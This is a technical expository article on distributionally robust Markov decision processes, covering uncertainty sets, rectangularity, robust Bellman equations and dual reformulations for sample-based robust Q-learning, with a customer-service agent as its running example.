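# Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes as a Training Objective for Agents: Model-Free and Model-Based Solutions

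## Training in one environment and deploying in another

A distributionally robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential decision-making in which the agent does not know exactly how its environment will respond to its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward in the environment that supplied the training data. The robust version looks for the policy that earns the most in the worst environment of a specified set around that one. Operations researchers developed the idea for problems in which they had to estimate probabilities from limited records. Reinforcement learning researchers now also apply it to deployment shift, a difference between the environment an agent trained in and the one it works in. In the monograph *Statistical Foundations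 of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) motivate the robust approach by pointing to the gap between simulators and the real world, where a policy that did well in training "may fail catastrophically" after a small change.

Suppose a customer-service agent must find a client's record before it can answer a question. It can query the live database or read last night's backup. During training, the live query succeeds 98% of the time; otherwise the session locks and the client gets no answer. An answer from the live record earns a reward of 1, and an answer from the backup, which may be out of date, earns 0.8. The agent learns to query the live database every time, which is the right choice in training. After deployment, the server is busier and the query succeeds only 70% of the time. If the agent has stopped learning, it keeps querying the live database and earns 0.7 per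 client on average, when the backup would have earned 0.8. Its training objective averaged reward over outcomes at their training frequencies, so it did not account for what a policy would earn at a 70% success rate.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this kind of problem using states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The state is the agent's current situation, which here is waiting for a record, holding a live record, holding a backup record, locked out, or finished. The action is what the agent does in that state. The reward r(s, a) is a number, by convention between 0 and 1, for taking action a in state s. The transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is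 a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

Because decisions have delayed effects, the agent needs a way to add up rewards over time. The usual way multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a policy from state s is the expected total:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

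With rewards between 0 and 1, this total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69. Longer horizons make these problems harder, and nearly every bound on the data an agent needs contains some power of 1/(1−γ).

The Q-function refines the value by fixing the first action as well. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

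Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q⋆(s′, a′)

The Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the best action in whatever state comes next. For the customer-service agent with γ = 0.9, the answer comes one step after the search, so querying the live database is worth 0.9 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.882 and reading the backup is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. At the deployed success rate of 70%, the value of querying the live database drops to 0.63. The two actions are equally valuable at a success rate of 80%, but the Bellman equation for the training environment does not show how near that point is.

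When the transition kernel is known, value iteration can solve the equation. It starts with any table of Q-values, substitutes it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new table, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the original error remains after fifty passes, regardless of the number of states. Computing a policy from a known kernel is called planning.

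### Learning from sampled transitions

An agent seldom knows the transition kernel. One model-based approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from data, store them, and plan as though the estimates were exact. Model-free methods adjust values or a policy directly from samples without estimating the kernel, which also saves memory. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of Q-values has 10,000 entries, while a full transition kernel has 10 million. Chen and colleagues count an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less space than the full kernel, no matter how many samples it uses.

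The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After taking action a in state s and landing in s′, the agent updates one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the entry moves. The expression in square brackets is the target. It resembles the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses one sampled next state instead of averaging over all possible next states.

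This substitution works because the ordinary target is an average over next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. The environment draws next states with those same probabilities, so the sampled target has the correct mean. For example, if the table already holds the right values for the later states, the sampled target for the live query is 0.9 when the query succeeds and 0 when it fails. The query succeeds with probability 0.98, so the mean is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.882, which is the true value. The sampled target is therefore an unbiased estimate, and repeated small updates average out its noise. This general method, stochastic approximation, goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951. Robust learning cannot use this update unchanged because a worst-case expectation is not a plain average over the training environment's next states.

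Even in the ordinary case, each target is unbiased only given the current table, and the table itself can still be biased. Its entries are noisy, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest of the true values, so Q-learning is prone to overestimate. This overestimation increases the amount of data it needs.

Sample complexity is the standard measure of that cost: the number of sampled transitions sufficient, or necessary, to bring the error below a tolerance ε with high probability. Researchers state it in terms of the number of states S, the number of actions A, the discount factor γ and the accuracy ε. For ordinary Q-learning with a simulator, Chen and colleagues prove that a number of samples of order

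SA / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

is enough, leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore quadruples the bill. The model-based route needs only the third power of 1/(1−γ), which no method can improve on, and at γ = 0.99 the difference is a factor of 100. Nor is it a weakness of the proof. The monograph includes an MDP with four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning, at the usual learning rates, really does pay the fourth power. When there is only one action, so that the method has no maximum to take, the extra factor disappears.

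### Three kinds of access to an environment

How the learner gets its samples matters as much as how many it gets. A generative sampler, which Kearns and Singh introduced as an object of study in 1999, gives the learner the most freedom. It is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner requests. The learner can request a thousand outcomes of the backup query without first steering a client conversation to the point where that query comes up. Theorists usually begin with this setting because it removes the need for exploration and leaves only the statistical question. Robotics, driving and games have simulators that come close to it. An ordinary episodic simulator is more restrictive because the learner can only start it and play it forward.

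On a single trajectory, the learner sees one continuous run of experience. It may choose its actions, but it cannot choose its next state or go back to try an alternative. For Q-learning that follows the trajectory of a fixed policy, the factor SA in the bound above becomes 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the long-run share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. If the agent reads the backup on one step in 10,000, that factor is at least 10,000 even when the whole table has a dozen entries. A second term, which hardly depends on ε, covers the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. When the learner picks its own actions, it must also balance trying unfamiliar ones against using those that already look good.

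A fixed dataset is the most restrictive of the three because another policy collected the data and the learner cannot add to it. If that policy always queried the live database, the log contains no evidence about the backup, and no algorithm can recover the missing information.

All of these draw their transitions from the training environment, whose transition kernel is called the nominal kernel in the robust literature. Even a simulator that returns a sample for every request will produce a 98% success rate if its makers built that rate into it. More samples give a more exact estimate of the nominal kernel, but no information about how far the deployed environment will depart from it.

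### What can change after training

The parts of an MDP, together with the agent's connection to it, give a list of the ways in which deployment can differ from training:

- The transitions change when the live query starts to fail more often, so that the same action in the same state leads somewhere else.
- The observations change when the database adopts a new date format and the agent mistakes a current record for an old one. The environment behaves as before, but the agent no longer perceives its state correctly.
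- The actions change when a security filter blocks or rewrites some of the agent's queries on their way out.
- The rewards or goals change when the company decides that an out-of-date answer is worse than none.
- The starting tasks change when a different mix of clients begins to write in.
- The policy itself changes when engineers compress the agent's neural network to save money, or retrain it for a second job, and it behaves differently in an unchanged environment.

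The robust objective addresses changes in the environment's dynamics. It keeps the states, actions and reward function fixed and lets the transition kernel vary within an uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues list changed task objectives among the reasons for robustness and note that the framework can include uncertain rewards. Their formal treatment keeps rewards fixed because uncertainty in the kernel is harder to handle.

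These categories overlap somewhat, because many action changes are equivalent to transition changes. For example, a filter that blocks one query in ten has the same effect on the next state as a database that fails one time in ten. An MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state, so an agent that has found this policy exactly stays optimal when the mix of starting tasks, and therefore of starting states, changes. An agent with only an approximation, accurate in the states it saw often and poor elsewhere, can do worse after such a change. Misread observations and altered policies fall outside the model because, under the model's assumptions, the agent knows its state and carries out the policy that training produced.

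### From uncertain estimates to a ball around a kernel

The worst-case approach to MDPs is more than fifty years old. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treated the problem as a game in which the policy maximises reward against the least favourable probabilities, and also gave a Bayesian version. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) described each unknown row of probabilities by linear inequalities, which could express statistical confidence limits or a verbal judgement of how likely something is. *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) already included robustness in reinforcement learning among its intended applications.

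The modern theory dates from two papers published in 2005. *Robust dynamic programming* was the journal version of Iyengar (2002). Iyengar criticized earlier work for giving no method of constructing the set of possible kernels and for requiring at least an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary planning. He proved that the Bellman equation has a robust counterpart when the set has a certain product structure, and he used statistical confidence regions to build sets that require only modest extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui, who wrote the other paper, came to the problem through aircraft routing, and Iyengar credits them with getting the computational results first.

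Iyengar's original concern was estimation error rather than deployment shift. An analyst estimates transition probabilities from historical data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Estimation error shrinks as records accumulate, and a confidence region shrinks with it, so the data determine how large the set should be. Training data can't determine how large the set should be for a change that comes after deployment, such as a busier server. A million more training queries would make the 98% estimate more precise but would not help predict the drop to 70%.

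The phrase "distributionally robust" came later and meant something different. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) treats the MDP's unknown parameters as random and has an adversary choose their distribution from those consistent with the decision maker's partial knowledge. Suppose the company is sure that the live query's success rate will never fall below 50%, and also believes with probability at least four fifths that it will stay at 98% or better. A plain robust agent uses only the first fact, values the live query at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and reads the backup. Under Xu and Mannor's criterion, the worst distribution consistent with both beliefs puts one fifth of its weight on 50% and the rest on 98%. The average success rate is 88.4%, so the live query is worth about 0.80 and the agent keeps using it.

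Here we can average the success rate before computing the value, and the same reasoning applies more generally. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the approach to more kinds of partial knowledge. They argue that in tasks of fixed length, if the parameters of different states are independent and no state recurs, a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean of the parameters. An adversary who picks a distribution over kernels therefore in effect picks their average, and the problem reduces to a standard robust MDP. Without such independence, the reduction can fail.

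The first usage was still current in 2018, when Chen, Yu and Haskell's *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* had the adversary choose a distribution over parameters. By contrast, Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, applied the name to MDPs whose transition kernels lie in a set, which Chen and colleagues define as a ball around a nominal kernel. In the older terminology, that is a robust MDP. The word "distributionally" still fits, because each row of a transition kernel is a probability distribution over next states and the worst case is taken over those distributions. But the newer formulation cannot represent a belief such as "98% with probability four fifths", so a designer has to express everything known or feared about deployment through the ball's shape and radius.

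## The robust objective and its uncertainty sets

A robust agent commits to a policy before it knows which kernel in the uncertainty set it will face. The robust value of a policy π from state s is its ordinary value under the worst of those kernels:

V^{π,σ}(s) = min over P in U^σ(P⁰) of V^{π,P}(s)

Here P⁰ is the nominal kernel, U^σ(P⁰) is the uncertainty set of radius σ around it, and V^{π,P}(s) is the expected discounted reward of π when the environment follows P. The agent looks for the policy with the largest robust value, which makes the objective a max-min problem:

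max over π of [ min over P in U^σ(P⁰) of V^{π,P}(s) ]

Researchers often describe the minimum as an adversary choosing the kernel after seeing the policy. The objective is useful even if the deployed environment isn't hostile, because the policy achieves at least its robust value whenever the deployed kernel lies in the set. At σ = 0 the set contains only P⁰, so the objective is the ordinary one.

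### Measuring distance from the nominal kernel

Most recent theory builds the set one row at a time. For each state-action pair, the row p of next-state probabilities may be any distribution within distance σ of the nominal row p⁰. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, use total variation (TV) distance and chi-square (χ²) divergence, while Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

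TV(p, p⁰) = ½ Σ_s′ |p(s′) − p⁰(s′)|

χ²(p, p⁰) = Σ_s′ (p(s′) − p⁰(s′))² / p⁰(s′)

KL(p, p⁰) = Σ_s′ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p⁰(s′) )

TV distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn p⁰ into p, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other two have no upper limit. For an action that either succeeds or fails, like the customer-service agent's live query, these are the radii a set needs before it includes a given drop in the success rate:

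| Nominal rate → worse rate | TV | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% → 80% | 0.18 | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| 98% → 70% | 0.28 | 4.00 | 0.58 |
| 60% → 32% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 100% → 99% | 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

A fall of 28 percentage points in the probability of success always gives a TV distance of 0.28. The χ² divergence is twelve times as large when the fall starts from 98% as when it starts from 60%, because the formula divides by the nominal probabilities, and at 98% the nominal probability of failure is only 2%. Chen and colleagues describe this geometrically, noting that the shape of a χ² set depends strongly on its centre, while a TV set has almost the same shape wherever its centre lies.

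Suppose an action has three possible next states, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values 10, 6 and 0. The nominal expectation is 7 + 1.2 + 0 = 8.2. A TV set of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability, which does the most damage when moved from the best outcome to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expectation drops to 7.2. The same method works for any row of the transition kernel. Jiao and Li (2025) observe in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the worst TV kernel moves probability from high-value next states to a fixed state with the lowest value.

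A χ² set of radius 0.1 also lowers the expectation to about 7.20, but by changing the probabilities of all three outcomes, to roughly 0.57, 0.24 and 0.18. A KL set of the same radius lowers it to about 6.63. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the distance is specified.

The literature also uses contamination sets and Wasserstein sets. A contamination set contains every mixture (1−R)p⁰ + Rq, where q is any distribution. The worst q puts all its probability on the lowest-value state, so with R = 0.1 the example gives 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38. A Wasserstein set limits the amount of probability moved from p⁰, weighted by the distance it moves. This requires a distance between states, which is easier to define for physical positions than for database records.

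### Rectangular sets

So far each row has had its own set. An uncertainty set for the whole kernel is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose each row from its set independently of the others. An s-rectangular set can also link the rows for different actions in the same state, but not rows in different states. For example, if the company knows that either the live database or the backup may degrade, but never both at once, an s-rectangular set can express this and an (s,a)-rectangular set cannot.

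*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a test for s-rectangularity. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every hybrid of any two of its kernels, where a hybrid copies the rows for some states from one kernel and the rows for the remaining states from the other.

The choice of uncertainty set affects the kind of policy the agent needs. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise because, as in rock-paper-scissors, an adversary could exploit a predictable action. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½ in which every optimal stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) picks one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

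### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity lets the agent and the adversary solve a long problem one step at a time. To see how, fix a policy π and a kernel P. The value of the policy satisfies

V^{π,P}(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^{π,P}(s′) ]

The adversary tries to minimise the agent's expected return. In a rectangular set, its choice of rows for one state does not restrict its choices for the others. The adversary therefore faces an MDP with the same states, in which an action is a choice of rows from the set and the reward is the negative of the agent's. Standard MDP theory then implies that a single kernel is worst from every starting state, and that the adversary can find it by minimising the right-hand side of the Bellman equation separately in each state.

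The agent then maximises. In an (s,a)-rectangular set the worst row for an action depends on the values of the next states but not on how often the agent picks that action. The agent can thus work out the worst case for each action separately and take the best, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

Q^{⋆,σ}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in U^σ(P⁰(· | s, a)) of Σ_s′ p(s′) max_a′ Q^{⋆,σ}(s′, a′)

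The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in using a worst-case expectation instead of the expectation under P⁰. In the three-outcome example, with γ = 0.9, an action with immediate reward 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 8.38 in the nominal environment and 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48 under the TV uncertainty set.

Value iteration still works, because the new right-hand side is also a γ-contraction: like the ordinary one, it multiplies the largest gap between two tables by at most γ. The proof takes two lines. Let V and W be two value tables whose entries differ by at most d, and let p be the worst row for W. Then

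min over q of Σ q V ≤ Σ p V ≤ Σ p W + d = ( min over q of Σ q W ) + d

Swapping V and W gives the reverse inequality, so the two worst cases also differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ and taking the maximum over actions leaves a difference of at most γd. Repeated substitution therefore converges to a single solution at the same geometric rate as in an ordinary MDP. Each pass takes more computation because it minimises over distributions for every state-action pair, though duality reduces each minimisation to a search over one number.

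The contraction proof does not use rectangularity, so iterating the robust Bellman equation still converges to a unique solution when the uncertainty set couples the states. However, minimising state by state ignores the coupling, so this solution is the robust value for a larger, rectangular set that contains the intended one.

### When the nominal transition is certain

If an action always leads to the same next state s′ in the training environment, the nominal row p⁰ puts probability 1 on s′. Any other distribution puts some probability on a state where p⁰ is zero. The χ² and KL formulas both divide by p⁰, so they give any such distribution an infinite divergence. The set therefore contains only the nominal row, whatever the radius, and the robust value equals the ordinary one. These sets can only reweight outcomes that already occur, so an agent trained on a simulator in which the backup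 never fails gets no protection against a failing backup.

A TV set behaves differently. The adversary may move probability σ from s′ to any state, including states that never follow this action in training, and will pick the one with the lowest value, V_min. The worst-case expectation is

(1−σ) V(s′) + σ V_min

Now suppose that every transition in a continuing discounted problem is deterministic and that the TV radius is σ throughout. The robust Bellman equation becomes

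V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1−σ) V(s′) ] + γσ V_min

The last term is the same number in every state and for every action. Let k = γσV_min / (1 − γ(1−σ)) and write V(s) = U(s) + k. The constants cancel, leaving

U(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1−σ) U(s′) ]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1−σ), so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy of a more short-sighted agent. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the new discount factor is 0.891 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 9. This agent prefers earlier rewards but does not learn to avoid any particular hazard, because in this model disaster is equally likely after every action. If episodes can end and rewards can be negative, the constant term may not apply to the final step and the equivalence can fail.

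The same algebra applies to contamination sets with any nominal kernel, with R in place of σ. For TV sets, it fails only when transitions are random, because the adversary then takes probability from the best outcomes first, and actions differ in how much value they lose.

### What happens without rectangularity

Coupled sets arise naturally. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one in which all states share a single KL budget, with each state weighted by how often it appears in the data, so a large error in one state is plausible only if the errors in the other states are small.

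In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), the result holds even when the set is a convex polyhedron, and it also rules out fast methods for very precise approximations unless P = NP. By contrast, robust value iteration solves rectangular problems in polynomial time.

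Grand-Clément gives a short proof of hardness, adapted from Goh and coauthors. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem that asks whether some round trip through n towns joined by one-way roads visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state with a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide, and only the starting town gives a reward, which is 1. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the roads, provided the probabilities flowing into each town also sum to 1. This constraint couples the states and limits the average time before the agent returns to the start to at most n steps. The adversary can make every return take exactly n steps, which lowers the value to 1/(1−γⁿ), if and only if the round trip exists. A fast way to evaluate the policy would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

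Some researchers have looked for coupled sets that avoid this. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément studied r-rectangular sets, in which every row is a fixed mixture of r underlying factors and only the factors vary independently. If ten states all depend on the load of one server, a change in that load changes all ten rows together. Goh and coauthors had already given an algorithm for evaluating a fixed policy on such sets, but it did not lead directly to a method for finding the best policy. Goyal and Grand-Clément found one by recasting policy evaluation as an MDP with r states, and they showed that a stationary policy is optimal. How far these results extend is now disputed. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues report that such sets are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or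 intractable, and Grand-Clément's recent notes appear to classify even the one-factor case as hard.

Kumar and colleagues study a simpler coupled set, a ball around the whole kernel in which all the rows share one budget. They point out that the hardness proof of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem relies on sets with many linear constraints, while the ball has essentially one. They also show that the ball is a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the rows, and use this to build evaluation algorithms. They call these problems "potentially tractable", which is fair because the hardness proof may not cover them, but no polynomial-time algorithm follows from that. Their analysis also assumes a radius small enough that every point in the ball is a valid kernel. No positive radius satisfies this if some nominal probability is zero, as in any environment with deterministic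 transitions.

Rectangular transitions do not guarantee a tractable problem if the costs are uncertain too. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the transition set is (s,a)-rectangular but the cost function comes from a finite, non-rectangular set.

### Are rectangular worst cases too pessimistic?

In a rectangular set, the adversary can degrade every step at once. Suppose a task has ten steps, each succeeds 98% of the time in training, and any failure ruins the task. The nominal chance of success is 82%. If the adversary can lower only one step's success rate to 88%, the worst-case chance is 73%. A rectangular TV set of radius 0.1 lets it lower all ten, which reduces the worst-case chance to 28%.

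Kumar and colleagues argue that this gets worse as problems grow. They compare a coupled ball with the smallest rectangular set containing it, like a sphere inside a cube. Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies near its corners, where every coordinate is extreme at the same time. In ten dimensions the sphere fills only about 0.25% of the cube, and this share falls exponentially as the dimension increases. Volume is an imperfect measure of pessimism, because the robust value depends on a single worst kernel, not the set's volume. But the adversary does choose kernels at the corners, so the concern is justified wherever simultaneous failures are much less likely than single ones.

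Rectangular sets can also remove any benefit from learning after deployment. This happens when the set is (s,a)-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its kernels. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which. The guarantee depends on which set represents this uncertainty. A set containing only the two possible kernels is s-rectangular but not convex, and learning helps because the agent can pick at random once and then stick with the action that leads to the good state. At γ = 0.9 this earns about 4.29 in the worst case, while the best stationary policy, which tosses a coin every time, earns 2.37. If the set also includes all mixtures of the two kernels, experience no longer helps and no policy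 can guarantee more than 2.37. An (s,a)-rectangular set also allows both actions to lead to the bad state, so the guarantee is 0.

Defenders of rectangularity can reply that its guarantee is cautious but still valid. If a rectangular set contains the realistic coupled set, the true worst case is at least as good as the computed one. They can also cite a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes. For a compact uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set's convex hull (all mixtures of its kernels) is s-rectangular. Solving every such problem by dynamic programming therefore requires this form of rectangularity.

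This reply shows that rectangularity is convenient, but not that its worst cases are realistic. The theorem also allows rewards to depend on the next state. In the standard formulation used here, rewards depend only on the current state and action, and Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular models keep good properties under that restriction. Coupled sets may therefore be usable in more cases than the theorem suggests.

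Shrinking the radius partly solves this problem. In the ten-step task, a TV radius of 0.01 lowers each step's success rate to 97% and gives a worst case of 74%, close to the 73% that results when a single serious fault lowers one step to 88%. But the smaller set no longer contains the kernel with that fault. Training on it prepares the agent for ten small faults, and the best policy for those may do badly against one large fault.

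### Choosing the radius

Iyengar used confidence regions as uncertainty sets to account for estimation error. If such a region contains the true kernel with probability at least 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true return is no lower than its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over all kernels in the region. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise.

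Samples cannot reveal deployment shift, so a designer has to start from the changes that seem possible. If the live query's success rate might fall from 98% to 70%, the set for that query needs a TV radius of 0.28, a χ² radius of 4 or a KL radius of 0.58. Using the same radius everywhere is simplest, but it fails in the customer-service example. A TV radius of 0.28 at every state-action pair lowers the value of the live query to 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. It also allows the backup, which never failed in training, to fail 28% of the time, which lowers its value to 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.52. The robust agent therefore keeps querying the live database, as the ordinary agent did, and would at any common radius below 0.9.

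Setting a separate radius for each state-action pair solves this. With a radius of 0.28 for the live query and 0.02 for the backup, the values are 0.63 and 0.71, so the agent switches to the backup. It would also switch under a KL set with a common radius of 0.30 or a χ² set with a common radius of 1.65, because these sets don't change the backup's deterministic transition. Switching is right if the backup is reliable. But if the backup merely never failed in the simulator, the agent has switched to an option whose risks the set cannot represent.

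The radius applies to every step, so its effect also grows with the horizon. Under a TV set of radius 0.01, the adversary can redirect one transition in a hundred on average, which at γ = 0.99 means about one redirection per effective horizon. KL sets also have a maximum size. Wang and colleagues show that once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal kernel, the adversary can make any possible next state certain. The agent then plans for the worst path that could occur in training, regardless of the frequencies in the nominal kernel. For the customer-service agent, p_min is 0.02, so this happens at a radius of about 3.9.

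## Rewriting the worst case so that samples can solve it

The robust Bellman equation uses the expected value of the next state under the worst row in the uncertainty set, but the sampler draws next states from the nominal row. In the three-outcome example (values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the sampled values average 8.2. The agent needs the expected value under the worst row in a KL set of radius 0.1, which is about (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) and gives 6.63.

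An agent that knew the worst row could correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its worst-case probability to its nominal probability. Here the weights are about 0.74, 1.19 and 2.41. But they depend on the nominal probabilities, which a model-free learner does not store, and on the values of all the possible next states. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using duality, as most of the literature does. Duality replaces the search for a worst row with a search for one or two numbers, and leaves only expectations under the nominal row.

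### The dual form

TV distance, χ² divergence and KL divergence are all f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of two probabilities and averages the result:

D_f(p, p⁰) = Σ_s′ p⁰(s′) f( p(s′) / p⁰(s′) )

*Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the three choices of f: |t − 1|/2 for TV, (t − 1)² for χ², and t log t for KL.

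To derive the dual, write each probability in the adversary's row as p(s′) = w(s′) p⁰(s′), and let E₀ stand for the expectation under the nominal row. The adversary wants to minimise E₀[wV], where V is the value of the next state. Its divergence E₀[f(w)] must not exceed σ, and its probabilities must sum to 1, so E₀[w] = 1. Attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the divergence limit and a multiplier η to the sum:

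E₀[wV] + λ( E₀[f(w)] − σ ) + η( 1 − E₀[w] )

Each next state's weight now appears only in its own term, w(V − η) + λf(w), so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. The minimum of each is −λ f*((η − V)/λ), where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over t ≥ 0, known as the convex conjugate of f. Choosing the best multipliers then gives

worst-case expectation = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of { η − λσ − λ E₀[ f*((η − V)/λ) ] }

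The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits this result to Ben-Tal and coauthors for discrete nominal distributions and to Shapiro for general ones. It proves that the two sides are equal when the radius is positive and f is continuous at 1. Even when λ and η are not optimal, the expression in braces never exceeds the worst case, so an agent still searching for the best values can only underestimate it.

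TV sets need one more condition, because reweighting p⁰ cannot put probability on states that have zero probability under p⁰. The survey adds a constraint involving V_min, the lowest value of any state.

For each of the three sets, solving for one multiplier by hand leaves one number to search for. In the table, (x)₊ means the larger of x and 0, and the η in the last two rows differs from the η above by a shift.

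| Set | Worst-case expectation of V |
|---|---|
| KL | max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E₀[exp(−V/λ)] − λσ |
| χ² | max over η of η − √( (1+σ) E₀[(η − V)₊²] ) |
| TV | max over η of E₀[min(V, η)] − σ(η − V_min) |

With 1,000 states, the adversary chooses 1,000 probabilities for each state-action pair, while the dual has one unknown, λ. In the KL example, λ = 5 gives 6.33, λ = 20 gives 5.93, and the best choice, λ ≈ 8.5, gives the true worst case of 6.63.

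### Why one sample does not fit into the KL formula

Ordinary Q-learning replaces an expectation with a single sample, but doing the same in the KL formula removes the robustness. With one sampled next state s′, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving V(s′) − λσ. This is largest at λ = 0, where it equals V(s′), so the target is the same as in ordinary Q-learning and averages 8.2 instead of 6.63.

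Using two samples helps only a little. If the agent draws two next states, treats each as having probability one half, and solves the KL problem exactly for that distribution, its estimates average about 7.59. They are still biased because the expectation is inside a logarithm. The average of logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average, so noise in the estimated expectation does not cancel out.

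Plugging in samples always biases the estimate of the robust value upward, which is dangerous for an agent that relies on it. For fixed multipliers, the dual expression is linear in the nominal probabilities, so its maximum over the multipliers is convex in them. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over noisy inputs is at least its value at the true input. Wang, Si and colleagues remove the bias by randomising the number of samples in each batch, while *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) uses an estimator whose bias shrinks as the batch grows.

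Another solution is to leave η in the formula. The logarithm appeared only because the KL row of the table had already solved for η. With both multipliers in place, the expectation is on the outside, and each sample contributes

η − λσ − λ f*((η − V(s′))/λ)

In the example, the best multipliers are λ ≈ 8.5 and η ≈ 16.0. With these, the three possible samples contribute about 8.81, 5.01 and −5.37 in place of their values of 10, 6 and 0. The average contribution under the nominal probabilities is 6.63, the worst-case value, so a single sample from the training environment gives an unbiased estimate of it. The agent can also find the multipliers from samples, because the slope of each sample's contribution is an unbiased estimate of the slope of the whole objective. It can adjust λ and η a little after every sample, as Q-learning adjusts its table.

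### When the multiplier approaches zero

This procedure often fails in practice because λ appears in a denominator. For a χ² set, after the same shift of η as in the table, each sample contributes

η − λ(1+σ) − (η − V(s′))₊² / (4λ)

The slope of this expression with respect to λ is (η − V(s′))₊²/(4λ²) − (1+σ). If η exceeds V(s′) by 1, the first term is 25 at λ = 0.1 and 2,500 at λ = 0.01. So with any fixed step size, a single sample can move the multiplier λ far from its optimum when λ is small.

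Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, encountered this problem in simulations. Stochastic gradient descent on the dual failed, and so did variants that kept λ above a gradually shrinking floor. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) also reports that λ is likely to approach zero in experiments.

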